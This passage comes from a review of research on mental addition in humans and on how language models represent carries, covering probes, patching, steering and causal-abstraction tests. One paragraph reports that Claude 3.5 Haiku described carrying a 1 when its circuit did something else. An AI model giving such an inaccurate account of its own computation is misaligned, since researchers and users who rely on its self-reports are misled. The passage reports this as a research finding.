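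Research on longer additions gives some support to the idea that tens play a special role. Neth and Payne found that when people added up lists of numbers, steps that reached a multiple of ten, such as going from 17 to 20, were faster than steps that fell short of it or went past it. Steps that started from a multiple of ten were faster still. But these results don't explain why sums to 9 should be quick.

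Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) make that point in their reply, *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?* They also report that the slope for the second row of the table is only 1 ms per unit without the sums to 10, so those sums alone cannot have produced the flat pattern.

The same data can support both sides. Among all 90 students, 4 + 5 took about 0.96 seconds and 3 + 4 about 1.06 seconds. Supporters of fast counting can say that people have to retrieve the answer because one of the numbers is 5, and supporters of retrieval can say that the answer, 9, is close to 10. The break at 4 depends on a small number of sums, so the choice of which ones to leave out matters a great deal.

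Chen and Campbell have a clearer objection to the counting routine. The routine needs five steps for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but the students who reported retrieval were 48 ms faster on 1 + 4. It would also be odd for this routine to become automatic, because it counts out both numbers, and children usually abandon that method for counting on from the larger number.

They also ran Campbell's model on the 12 sums in the first row of the table. The number of cycles it needed correlated at 0.96 with the students' times. A retrieval model can therefore produce an almost straight line, but this doesn't favour retrieval over counting, since the sum alone correlated at about 0.95 with the same times. The model also overestimated the times for sums with a 1. Thevenot and Barrouillet add that it predicts a similar effect of size for the other small sums, where they found none.

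Chen and Campbell also object that the students were asked about their strategies only after solving every sum six times. They might have worked out an answer at first and remembered it later, in which case the analysis would count a slow calculation as retrieval. This probably happened to some extent, but it is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Chen and Campbell estimate that working out a sum that totals 7 takes roughly 250 ms longer than remembering it, and in the final round the students worked out 22% of all their answers to such sums. Calculating that often would add about 55 ms to the average time, but times rose by about 190 ms between 2 + 1 and 3 + 4. For calculation to explain the whole rise, the students would have to have calculated much more often in the first session, or much more slowly.

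### Practice that does not carry over

If people solve 4 + 3 and 4 + 2 with the same counting routine, practising the first should make them faster at the second. Campbell and Chen tested this with 108 people in three experiments, reported in *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition*. Practice on 4 + 3 did not speed up 4 + 2 or 4 + 1, although people got faster at sums they repeated.

The method can detect counting when people are known to count. In alphabet arithmetic, where B + 3 means stepping from B to E, practice on B + 3 made people faster at B + 2. Chen and Campbell describe similar results for adding zero, where practising some sums sped up others. This suggests that people add zero by applying a rule.

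This is probably the best evidence for retrieval, and the 2020 reply doesn't address it. But it isn't conclusive, because a routine that adults have used thousands of times may not get faster with a few more trials, unlike one they have just learned for letters. Chen and Campbell answer that small sums still have room to improve, because repeating them makes people faster. But people could be getting faster because they remember the particular sum, so this is weak evidence that the counting routine could get any faster.

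Baroody, in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, also argues that Chen and Campbell's evidence for retrieval can be interpreted in other ways. In the 1980s, Baroody suggested that children replace slow counting with rules that become automatic, such as the rule that adding 1 gives the next number. In young children who are still learning this rule, training in it carries over to new sums. Chen and Campbell don't dispute that, but they found no such transfer in adults.

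### Following a finger and scanning the brain

A response time shows only when a calculation ends. To see some of what happens before that, Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (*Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, 2017) asked 30 adults to slide a finger across a tablet to the answer's position on a line from 0 to 10. The problem appeared only once the finger was moving, and the tablet recorded the finger's whole path.

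The finger first headed for the larger number, even when that number came second, and then turned toward the answer. The turn finished later as the smaller number increased. For sums that started from 5, each extra unit delayed the path by about 52 ms. Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues conclude that people start from the larger number and move along a mental number line in quick steps.

These results fit counting better than a single act of recall, but they don't fit the routine proposed by Uittenhove and colleagues, in which adults count out both numbers. People who favour fast counting therefore disagree about what adults count. Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues also accept that a step-by-step search through a table of memorised sums would produce the same results.

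The task may have encouraged people to think of numbers as positions. Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues consider this unlikely because total movement times rose by 21 to 26 ms per unit of the smaller number, much as in studies with spoken answers. But two methods can take equally long, so similar times are weak evidence that people used the same method in both tasks. The gradual turn is also an average over many trials. If people turned sharply at a different moment on each trial, the average path would still look smooth, just as Siegler's averages made several strategies look like one.

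In *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 128 people, from 8-year-olds to adults, while they solved small sums. Many 8- and 9-year-olds count openly. The researchers reasoned that if adults still count, the brain regions that respond to the size of a sum in these children should respond to it in adults too. If adults have switched to recalling answers from memory, other regions should take over.

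They found three such regions in the youngest children, including part of the intraparietal sulcus, an area involved in processing numbers. In participants over ten, activity in these regions still rose with the size of the sum when neither number was above 4, but not reliably when one was. Once the researchers removed ties and sums to 10, response times no longer showed the break. Adults answering aloud slowed by 59 ms per unit when neither number was above 4 and by 67 ms when one was. So Chen and Campbell seem to have been right that the break in response times depends on which sums researchers include, but the brain data still showed a break.

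The brain evidence is weaker than the contrast between "rose" and "did not rise" suggests. When the researchers compared the two kinds of sum directly in adults, only one of the three regions, the intraparietal one, showed a reliable difference. A separate analysis also found a reliable difference in the left caudate, part of a group of deep brain structures involved in learning procedures. The sums with a number above 4 also covered a narrower range of answers (6 to 9, compared with 3 to 7), which makes a trend harder to detect. People may also use more varied strategies for those sums, as Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues suggest, which would make any pattern less clear.

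### The argument since 2025

The latest studies have not settled the matter. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, tested 61 first and sixth graders. By sixth grade, the problem-size effect had disappeared for ties, as one would expect if the children had switched to memory. It remained for other sums. The fast-counting theory requires different mechanisms for very small and slightly larger sums, but the study found no sign of them. Andras and Macizo therefore favour retrieval. Their argument rests mainly on the lack of evidence for separate mechanisms, since a size effect that lasts into sixth grade doesn't by itself rule out counting.

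*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) tries to combine the two theories. The model uses either counting or retrieval, whichever it predicts will be faster. Practice strengthens its memory for answers and speeds up each counting step. It reproduced data from adults who practised alphabet arithmetic for three weeks, including the surprising result that they memorised larger sums before smaller ones. This makes sense if counting the few steps in a small sum is already so fast that retrieval saves no time. At the end of training, the model still used both methods.

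*A Small Math Model* (2025) rebuilds a theory of how children choose strategies as a small network inspired by language models. The network's use of finger-counting rises while it learns to add, then falls to zero. So a model can learn to add with or without keeping a counting strategy, and a working simulation doesn't show which happens in people.

The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Researchers who favour fast counting accept that adults retrieve the answers to ties, and probably to many small sums with a number above 4. Chen and Campbell accept that adults sometimes calculate larger sums deliberately. The remaining dispute is mostly about how adults solve the 12 sums of two different numbers from 1 to 4.

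For sums like 6 + 9, how adults say they find the answer varies more between the groups studied. The students in Geneva reported retrieving only 24% of answers above 10 from memory, excluding ties such as 6 + 6. An earlier study of adults found 47%, and Chen and Campbell say that Canadians typically report calculating, rather than retrieving, 25–50% of such answers. So the table of single-digit sums that Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) has memorised resembles what some adults use for 6 + 9, but many others seem to calculate the answer.

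### What people can report about their own adding

If Uittenhove and colleagues are right, people can sincerely say that they remembered an answer when they had counted. The researchers described retrieval to the students as "you remember the answer that comes spontaneously to your mind". Anyone who counted without noticing would choose that description, so their answer about method shows what adding felt like but doesn't establish how the sum came to mind.

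Reports of slower methods are much more reliable than reports of "I just knew it". When the Geneva students said they had counted to reach an answer above 10, their times depended mainly on the smaller number, which fits with counting. When they said they had split a sum, as in 9 + 3 = 9 + 1 + 2, they were faster when the two numbers were further apart, which fits with the larger one being close to 10 and the smaller one being easy to split. People seem able to describe steps that they take deliberately, one at a time.

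Asking people to report their strategies can also change how they add. Uittenhove and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this, so they collected the reports in a separate session. Chen and Campbell objected that these reports came too late. Both problems are hard to avoid, because a researcher has to ask either during the trials being studied or at some other time.

Researchers can't always use response times to correct the reports, either. Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021) studied people learning alphabet arithmetic, a new skill that researchers can follow from the start. They concluded that one commonly used measure, a difference in how long people take to check equations, cannot show that learners have moved from counting to retrieval.

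This weakens the contrast with language models. Haiku's explanation described carrying a 1 when its circuit seemed to do something else, and people may also misdescribe a process they cannot observe. But a person who counts without noticing reports no steps, while Haiku's explanation included steps that researchers did not find. Psychologists' experience with reports of counting and splitting is therefore no reason to trust a model's detailed description of its steps.

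### Which human model do researchers borrow?

The dispute over retrieval hardly affects column addition, the method taught in school. Children learn it as a written procedure, and its rule is the same however they get the answer to 3 + 4. So a carry in a network would be evidence of column addition, not of how people add in their heads.

Psychologists have combined retrieval and procedure in one model. According to *A Rule-Based Computational Model of Cognitive Arithmetic* (2017), Ashcraft's early model used retrieval for the basic facts and a carrying step for two-digit sums. A researcher could find one of these parts in a network without the other. For example, Haiku's stored answer for the last digit of 6 + 9 resembles retrieval, but it doesn't imply that Haiku has a carrying step.

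Researchers should be more careful with the word "retrieval". If they find that a network goes directly from 3 + 4 to 7, they can reasonably call it a lookup, but they don't have good reason to say that adults do the same. Fast counting should pass through intermediate numbers, such as 5 and 6 on the way from 4 to 7. Researchers can look for these steps in a network's activations, whereas psychologists have to infer them from delays of 20 to 50 ms.

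Other human models seem closer to Haiku's circuit than the school method does. Stanislas Dehaene, who also worked on the finger-tracking study, proposed the triple-code model in 1992. In this model, people represent numbers as written digits, as words and as approximate quantities. They use the words to recall memorised facts such as 6 + 9 = 15, and the quantities to compare numbers and estimate. Haiku also has one path for approximate size and another for exact facts about digits.

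The resemblance is only an analogy. A person who recalls 6 + 9 = 15 gets the ten as well as the 5, while Haiku's exact path supplies only the last digit and relies on the estimate for the rest. The triple-code model explains why someone can know that 36 + 59 is about 90 before working it out, but it isn't a claim that people find exact answers by matching a last digit to an estimate.

In Campbell's model, a sum activates many stored facts, partly because their answers are close in size, and the exact match has to outcompete them. Similarly, the rough path in Haiku supports a range of answers near 92, and the last digit helps to pick out 95. But Campbell built the model for single-digit sums, so it makes no prediction about 36 + 59 as a whole.

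Campbell's model could still be tested on Haiku's lookup for 6 + 9. The strongest competitors in that model are neighbouring sums that share a number, such as 6 + 8, 5 + 9 and 7 + 9. If Haiku's lookup works similarly, weakening the feature for 6 + 9 should make Haiku answer with a last digit of 4 or 6 more often than with an unrelated digit such as 1. If the errors were spread evenly over the other digits, Haiku would have a table of sums without the competition that, in Campbell's model, explains why larger sums slow people down.

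## Whether language models represent and use a carry

In 445 + 555, a carry from the units passes through the other two columns and makes the answer 1000. In 445 + 554, there is no carry and the answer is 999. A child who adds in columns comes to the first digit last, and knows every carry by then. A model that writes one digit per token has to start with either a 1 or a 9, and the right choice depends on the units digits of the two numbers.

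One remedy is to let the network write the units first, which helped some of the small networks that Qiu and colleagues trained. Models that have learned the usual order do badly at this. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) reports that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2025, got 57% of sums right when asked to write its answers backwards, and 86% right on a separate set with answers in the normal order. So a language model usually has to work out the carries before it writes the first digit, or answer without some of them.

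### A lookahead of one column

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) gave Mistral 7B (2023), Gemma 7B (2024) and Llama 3 8B (2024) sums of between two and eleven three-digit numbers. Mistral and Gemma write one digit per token. Just before they wrote the first digit of a two-number sum, linear probes could read that digit from their activations with high accuracy, and the tens digit less accurately. For the units digit, probe accuracy stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing.

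The researchers inferred that the models look only one column ahead. On this account, a model adds the digits in the current column and judges the incoming carry from the raw sum of the next column alone:

- **147 + 293.** The tens add up to 13, so they produce a carry whatever the units do. The model should get the first digit of 440 right.
- **147 + 255.** The tens add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one. The model ignores the units and has to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

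To test this, Baeumel and colleagues made five sets of 100 sums with different patterns of carries. Mistral and Gemma often got the first digit wrong in the two sets where the tens digits add up to nine, whether or not the units produced a carry. They rarely got it wrong in the other three sets.

The researchers also predicted how often the models should get the first digit right. The tens can have 19 different totals, from 0 to 18, and only a total of nine forces a guess:

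- predicted accuracy = (18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

Gemma scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. These scores are close to the calculated figure, but the calculation treats all 19 totals as equally common. Two random digits add up to nine, the most common total, 10% of the time, so a model that guessed in those cases would be right only about 95% of the time overall. Three of the four scores are higher than that, so the models probably make some use of the units digits. This would fit with probes reading the units digit slightly better than chance.

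The rule predicts lower accuracy when there are more numbers to add. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, so more totals are ambiguous. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, and the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. Baeumel and colleagues predicted 87.8% accuracy for four numbers (about 85% allowing for how common each total is). Accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts, and somewhat further for sums of eight or more numbers.

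Llama 3's tokens hold three digits, so it can work out a short chain of carries in one step. But with six-digit numbers, it has to write the first three digits of the answer before the last three. In 111,382 + 111,634, the hundreds digits add up to nine, so they carry into the thousands only because the tens carry into them. Llama often got the thousands digit wrong in sums like this, but not when the hundreds digits produced a carry by themselves. A model can therefore have a short lookahead even when it writes more than one digit at a time.

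It is unclear how far this applies to newer or larger models. Juan and colleagues found that Gemma 4 12B (2026) has a whole two-digit answer ready before it writes the first digit, but it only needs to look ahead one column to do this. Long chains of carries aren't always hard. The three versions of Olmo that Dalton tested solved 97–100% of sums in which a carry passes through every column, but only 66–74% of sums whose digits suggest carries without forming a long chain. The long chains may have been easier because their digits were less varied, and half of these answers included written working, so the results are not a clean test of the lookahead rule.

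### Patching one digit at a time

The errors show which columns affect a digit, but not whether anything inside the model stores a carry. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and four colleagues studied four 2024 models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each column, they selected the MLP neurons whose activity depended most on the column's two digits. They then patched one group at a time. For example, Llama normally answers 578 to 347 + 231. If the units neurons receive their activations from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer should become 573, with only the last digit changed.

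In Llama 3 8B, the predicted number became the model's answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for Llama 3 70B were about half as high. These groups of neurons clearly affect particular digits, but together they included about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B.

The researchers then used the same method to look for the carry. They patched the units neurons in 347 + 231 = 578 with activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units add up to 12. The answer should be 582 if those neurons also pass on the carry, and 572 if they control only the last digit. Across 200 pairs of this kind, the patch mostly raised the probability of answers like 572. Patching the tens neurons gave the same result, favoring answers like 528 over 628. The researchers suggest that a separate mechanism handles carries.

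That may be right, but they had chosen the neurons using only sums without carries. A neuron that activates when the units add up to ten or more would have stayed inactive in those sums, so the selection could easily have missed it. The result also counts slightly against the idea that the model combines an estimate with an exact last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) seems to do. With an estimate of 578, that method would give 582, the closest number ending in 2, rather than 572. But an estimate a few units too low would still give 572.

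*Modular Arithmetic* brings the column view closer to the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues described. A neuron that responds to even answers was in the units group, and one that responds to answers from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. Some heuristics could therefore be parts of a method that handles each column separately, although the researchers checked only a small selection of neurons. Gemma 2 9B also fits the lookahead rule. When writing the hundreds digit, it had a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a group for the tens that was large in only a few layers, and none for the units.

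### A carry with a fractional part

The errors on sums like 147 + 255 could come from a slightly imprecise estimate of the total rather than a short lookahead. The answer, 402, is just above 400, so a model with such an estimate would have trouble choosing between 3 and 4 as the first digit.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose an explanation of this second kind. They studied Qwen3-4B (2025), which writes one digit per token, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. With three numbers, a column can receive a carry of 0, 1 or 2. They suggest that the model does not work with these whole numbers directly but with a continuous quantity, the carry potential. To find the carry potential into a column, one divides the raw sum of the next column by 10, that of the one after by 100, and so on, and adds up the results. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and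 the units to 11, so the potential into the hundreds is:

- 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

This is the same as adding the numbers without their hundreds, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, and dividing by 100. Rounding 1.51 down gives the correct carry, 1.

On this account, which Wen and colleagues call noisy quantization, the model has a slightly wrong value for the potential and rounds that down. They assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, and their best estimate of its standard deviation for Qwen3-4B is 0.05. The chance of a wrong carry then depends on how close the potential is to a whole number:

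| Carry potential | Distance to the nearest whole number | Chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 0.49 | Practically none |
| 1.90 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 1.95 | 0.05 | 16% |
| 1.98 | 0.02 | 34% |

The error rate should be high when the potential is near a whole number, and low and flat in between. This predicted curve fit Qwen's off-by-one errors fairly well, explaining 80% of the variation in their rate. The researchers stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so earlier mistakes could not have produced the pattern. Qwen3-8B (2025) and Gemma 3 4B (2025) showed a similar pattern. The estimated noise rose to 0.12 when Qwen3-4B added four numbers and to 0.25 when it added five. At 0.25, even a potential of exactly 1.5 would lead to a wrong carry about 5% of the time.

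The error curve doesn't show that the carry potential is the right explanation, because a short lookahead would produce similar errors. In a two-number sum where the tens add up to nine, the potential into the hundreds is always between 0.90 and 1.08. Both accounts therefore predict the mistakes that Baeumel and colleagues observed. Other sums would separate them:

| Sum | Raw sum of the tens | Potential into the hundreds | One-column lookahead | Noisy potential |
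|---|---|---|---|---|
| 249 + 349 = 598 | 8 | 0.98 | Easy | Hard |
| 251 + 350 = 601 | 10 | 1.01 | Easy | Hard |
| 241 + 350 = 591 | 9 | 0.91 | A guess | Fairly easy |

Models would make fewer mistakes on these short sums than on sums of three ten-digit numbers, but their order of difficulty should still differ from a person's. A person who adds in columns would find all three short sums about equally easy, apart from the extra carries.

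### Whether the potential replaces the carry

The carry is the whole-number part of the potential, so a model that represents 1.51 accurately also has the information that the carry is 1, but it may never represent the carry as a separate step. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits have a raw sum of 5. A model could round 1.51 down to 1 and add 5 to get 6, or it could add 5 and 1.51 to get 6.51 and round down only at the end. The two methods always give the same digit, but only the first uses a carry. The second is closer to a very precise version of the estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

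Wen and colleagues mapped Qwen's last-layer activations in two dimensions. The activations formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model could write next, and each cluster split into smaller groups by incoming carry. Additions with the same raw sum formed a line that ran from one digit's cluster to the next as the potential increased, and most mistakes lay in the gaps between groups. The potential therefore still affects the activations just before the model writes a digit, which fits rounding at the end better than a whole-number carry fixed much earlier.

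The smaller groups are weaker evidence for a carry than they seem. If the model is about to write a 3, a carry of 0 goes with a raw sum ending in 3, a carry of 1 with one ending in 2, and a carry of 2 with one ending in 1. Groups that differ in their carry therefore also differ in their raw sum, and the map can't show whether the carry or the raw sum separates them. The probe results have a similar problem, because although probes could read the incoming carry from the last layer with 97% accuracy, they could also read the last digit of the raw sum and the digit the model was about to write with 99% accuracy, and those two digits together determine the carry.

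The order in which quantities appear doesn't suggest the school method either. A person who adds in columns needs the raw sum and the carry before the answer digit. In Qwen3-4B, probes could read little about the raw sum or the answer digit until layer 24 of 36, where both became much easier to read and the estimate of the potential improved sharply.

Small networks trained only to add offer some evidence that the continuous potential may be a stage in learning a carry. Wen and colleagues compared two versions of such a network from Quirke and colleagues' work. In the less trained version, activations ran continuously from one digit to the next, and errors followed the bathtub curve. In the fully trained version, the digits formed more isolated clusters. The potential therefore seems better understood as one way of encoding the information in a carry, perhaps an imprecise one, than as evidence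 that the model does without that information.

Wen and colleagues also used the idea to correct Qwen's mistakes. They trained one probe to read the last digit of a column's raw sum and another to estimate the potential. If the model was about to write a digit that did not match the raw sum plus a plausible carry, they replaced it with the digit the probes implied. They allowed for an error of 0.1 in the potential, so an estimate of 1.95 made carries of both 1 and 2 plausible. The method raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%, and the share of fully correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. Without the allowance, it corrected more wrong digits but also made more correct ones wrong, and the gain was smaller.

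Errors in estimating the carry limited this method more than errors in estimating the raw sum. When the researchers removed the allowance and supplied the true carry instead of the probe's estimate, 96.0% of digits were correct, compared with 90.5% when they supplied the true raw sum. Qwen's activations evidently contain better information than its answers reflect. But a single probe trained to predict the correct digit did almost as well as the two probes together, at 89.1%, so the gain doesn't depend on reading a carry potential. The method also can't show that Qwen uses the potential, because it overrides the model's answer without changing the computation that led to it.

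### Trying to change a carry inside Olmo

Dalton tried to change the carry itself. The internal experiments used two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and both wrote out their working. The early version had been trained on example answers, and the final version had also been trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Linear probes could read some carry information, but not very accurately. At the end of the prompt, they identified the carry into a column with 71% accuracy in the early version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Two thirds of the way through the working, accuracy was 57% and 61%, hardly better than that baseline. As with Yan's probes, even the higher figures don't show that the model had computed a carry.

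For the interventions, Dalton used sums in which a different carry should change just one digit of the answer. For instance, 1324 + 2413 = 3737 has no carry from the units, while 5249 + 1128 = 6377 has one, although both answers end in 7. If the model stores the carry separately, moving it from the second sum to the first should change 3737 to 3747. Dalton tried to do this in three ways:

- **Steering.** Dalton pushed the activations in the direction that the probes associated with the opposite carry, at two layers and three points in the text. On 73 problems, this made the predicted answer no more likely than pushing in random directions did.
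- **A learned intervention.** Dalton trained an alignment map on 1,024 pairs of sums to find the part of the activations that should hold the carry. On 64 new pairs, swapping that part gave the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the early version and 12.5% for the final one. That is one pair and eight pairs, even though the swap replaced about half of the activation's dimensions.
- **Patching.** Dalton replaced all the activations at layer 27 for the eight tokens just before the model worked on the column in question. This never gave the predicted answer in 64 pairs.

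The patch left all the other digits unchanged in 92% of cases, so the failure wasn't due to general damage. In a follow-up with 15 pairs taken from Olmo's own working, patching made the predicted digit slightly more likely. Dalton treats this result as exploratory because the method had already failed the controlled test.

### Carries in the written working

Carries that Olmo had written down in its chain of thought were much more important. The final version wrote the working for 51 four-digit sums. Dalton then had the early version, an intermediate version and the final version continue from that working, while blocking their attention to particular statements. In a typical pair of statements, Olmo might add the tens to get 12, write 2 and carry 1, then add the hundreds as 2 + 4 + 1. Dalton calls such a pair a carry episode.

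| Hidden from the model | Early version | Intermediate version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.9% correct | 78.6% | 92.9% |
| Two random statements | 89.3% | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| A carry episode | 57.1% | 60.7% | 53.6% |

Hiding only the statement that used the carry did not change the digit in that column much more often than hiding a random statement. This makes sense if the model could still get the carry from the statement before the hidden one.

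Hiding a carry episode also changed digits in other columns and sometimes stopped the model from finishing its answer, so the loss in accuracy isn't due to the missing carry alone. The sample was small, and the results do not show that reinforcement learning made the model depend more on written carries. In another test, Dalton gave both versions ten sums they could solve without any working, along with working that had led the early version to a wrong answer. The early version repeated the wrong answer on all ten sums, and the final version gave it on seven.

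This resembles what people do on paper, where they write a small 1 above the next column to avoid having to remember it. If Olmo can read the carry from its own text, it has less need to store one in its activations. Researchers looking for a human-like carry may therefore be more likely to find it in a model's written working than in its activations. But a written carry is evidence only about how the model adds when it writes out the steps. Olmo also solved 98–99% of a set of two- and four-digit sums without any working, and hiding statements in a chain of thought can't show how it did that.

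### Why the internal interventions may have failed

Dalton leaves several explanations open. One is that Olmo stores the carry, but spreads it over many tokens and layers or encodes it in a way that a linear method can't find. The carry potential of Wen and colleagues could be an example, since the activations they mapped were hard to separate with a linear method. Nonlinear encoding could explain why steering and the alignment map failed, but it doesn't explain well why patching failed. Patching replaces the whole activation, so it should move the carry however the model encodes it, as long as the carry is in the patched tokens and layer.

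It therefore seems more likely that Dalton looked in the wrong places, or that the carry was not in one place. All the digits of the original sum stay in the prompt, so later layers can use them to recompute the carry, as a person could if someone erased their note of it. Dalton tried patching one, two and eight tokens at nearly every layer, but on only 16 sums, and then tested the best settings further. Patching longer stretches of text, or several layers at once, might have worked.

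The remaining possibility is that the hypothesis is wrong and Olmo has no separate carry to change. Olmo could add without one by combining an estimate with an exact last digit, or by adding the raw sum and the potential and rounding at the end. The failures fit this explanation, but they fit the others too. Running the same tests on a network known to use a carry would help distinguish between them. If the tests succeeded there and still failed in Olmo, it would be more plausible that the hypothesis is wrong.

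### Interventions that did change the answer

In small networks trained only to add, Quirke and colleagues changed a carry by patching, and the digit that should depend on it changed too. The results are less clear in general language models. Wen and colleagues made Qwen3-4B write a 5 instead of a 4 by pushing its last-layer activations from the average for "raw sum 3, carry 1" toward the average for "raw sum 3, carry 2". Of the four sums they show, the two in which the potential was close to 2 needed a smaller push, as their theory predicts. But the two averages differ in both the carry and the digit the model is about to write. A push toward "write 5" just before the output would have the same effect even if Qwen had no carry.

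In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, a learned intervention on the carry in two-digit sums did better than Dalton's, with success rates of up to 35% in Gemma 2 (2024) and 65% in Llama 3.1 8B (2024). In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3.1 8B answer 27 + 64 with 81 instead of 91, as if the carry had disappeared. But they consider the effect spurious because the model adds almost equally well without the part of its activations that they changed.

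## Whether a wrong hypothesis can pass the causal tests

Sutter and colleagues seemed to remove the carry from Llama 3.1 8B (2024), but they distrust the result because the test has a weakness. This test is the standard way to check whether a network follows a particular algorithm, so the weakness matters whenever researchers look for a human strategy in a network.

### Swapping one variable

For the school method, a test based on causal abstraction works as follows:

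1. Write the algorithm as a graph, with arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it. The graph in *MIB* has a carry that depends on the two units digits. The carry and the two tens digits then determine the first part of the answer.
2. Choose two sums, called the base and the source. The base might be 27 + 64, which has a carry of 1, and the source 18 + 11, which has a carry of 0.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but use the carry from the source. The tens become 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 and the last digit is still 1, so the answer is 81.
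4. Run the network on both sums. Copy the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the two answers. If the network also gives 81, it matches the algorithm on this pair.

Researchers repeat this with many pairs and report how often the answers match, which is called interchange intervention accuracy. An intervention with no effect also produces a match when both sums have the same carry, because the swap should then change nothing. A carry occurs in 45% of random two-digit sums, so two random sums have the same carry about half the time (0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505). The baseline for random pairs is therefore about 50%, and a score near it is no evidence of a carry in the model.

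The fourth step is the hardest, because nobody knows in advance where the network keeps its carry, if it has one. The carry could be spread over all 4,096 numbers in an activation. Distributed alignment search deals with this by learning an alignment map, usually a rotation that turns the activations so that one or a few coordinates hold the variable. In the simplest case, the map picks out a single direction v, and the swap is:

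- new activation = base + (v · source – v · base) × v

Here "v · base" is the position of the base activation along v. The formula replaces it with the source activation's position along v and leaves the rest of the base activation unchanged. The search starts from a random direction and adjusts it, without changing the model, until the model's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then test the direction on new pairs.

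This lets them find variables that no single neuron holds. But because they search for a direction that makes the network behave as if it had a carry, they might find such a direction even if the network normally adds without a carry.

### Maps that do the work themselves

A rotation can find only variables that the network represents in a simple linear form. Some quantities, such as the carry potential that Wen and colleagues described, may not have such a form, so researchers may want to use more flexible maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, nonlinear methods were substantially better at locating variables.

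But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that completely unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
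- The network solves the task.

In rough terms, the activations still contain 27 and 64, so a sufficiently flexible map can recover both numbers and calculate the carry itself. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to 81. A match then reflects what the map can compute, and the school method would pass whether or not the network used it.

The researchers also showed that this can happen in practice. They gave Pythia models (2023) sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. A nonlinear map matched this algorithm perfectly even to untrained models with random weights. It could also match the algorithm to the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began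 to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage of training.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but researchers may not be able to find it, and it may not work on new inputs. The map failed when the training and test sentences contained different names. In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, even a nonlinear map scored only about 50% for one of the three algorithms tested. The researchers attribute this to the map not being flexible enough.

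If a linear map fails to find a carry, researchers may reasonably suspect that the carry has a nonlinear form, but a nonlinear map could succeed even if the model uses no carry. In the Pythia experiments, the success of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely than the success of nonlinear maps did. Sutter and colleagues see this as an intuitive reason to prefer linear maps, but say they cannot justify the preference formally. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself.

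### Many explanations for one small network

A second problem is that several algorithms can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR gives the last digit of the sum of two binary digits.

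The researchers first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them, as Nikankin and colleagues did with Llama. They found 85 circuits that solved the task perfectly on their own. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations as sets of logical steps, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They then started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, as researchers do when they look for a carry. They tried two:

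- Check whether at least one input is 1, check whether they are not both 1, and require both conditions.
- Check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either.

Both algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network. Each placement counts as a separate explanation, but they involve only two algorithms. The two algorithms always give the same answer, and the test did not show which one the network used. This matters for human strategies because column addition and combining an estimate with an exact last digit also always give the same answer.

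It is hard to say how far this applies to language models. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of successful placements rose from 8 to 3,700. But the number of explanations fell as the researchers trained a network on more tasks at once, up to four. Language models are much larger than these networks and learn far more tasks. If both trends continue, the larger size would make the problem worse and the extra tasks would reduce it. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may not have the same problem, but think anyone who assumes they don't should show why.

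### An accidental route to the right answer

Even a rotation can find a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a tiny network that copies its input x:

- hidden numbers = (x, 0, x)
- output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

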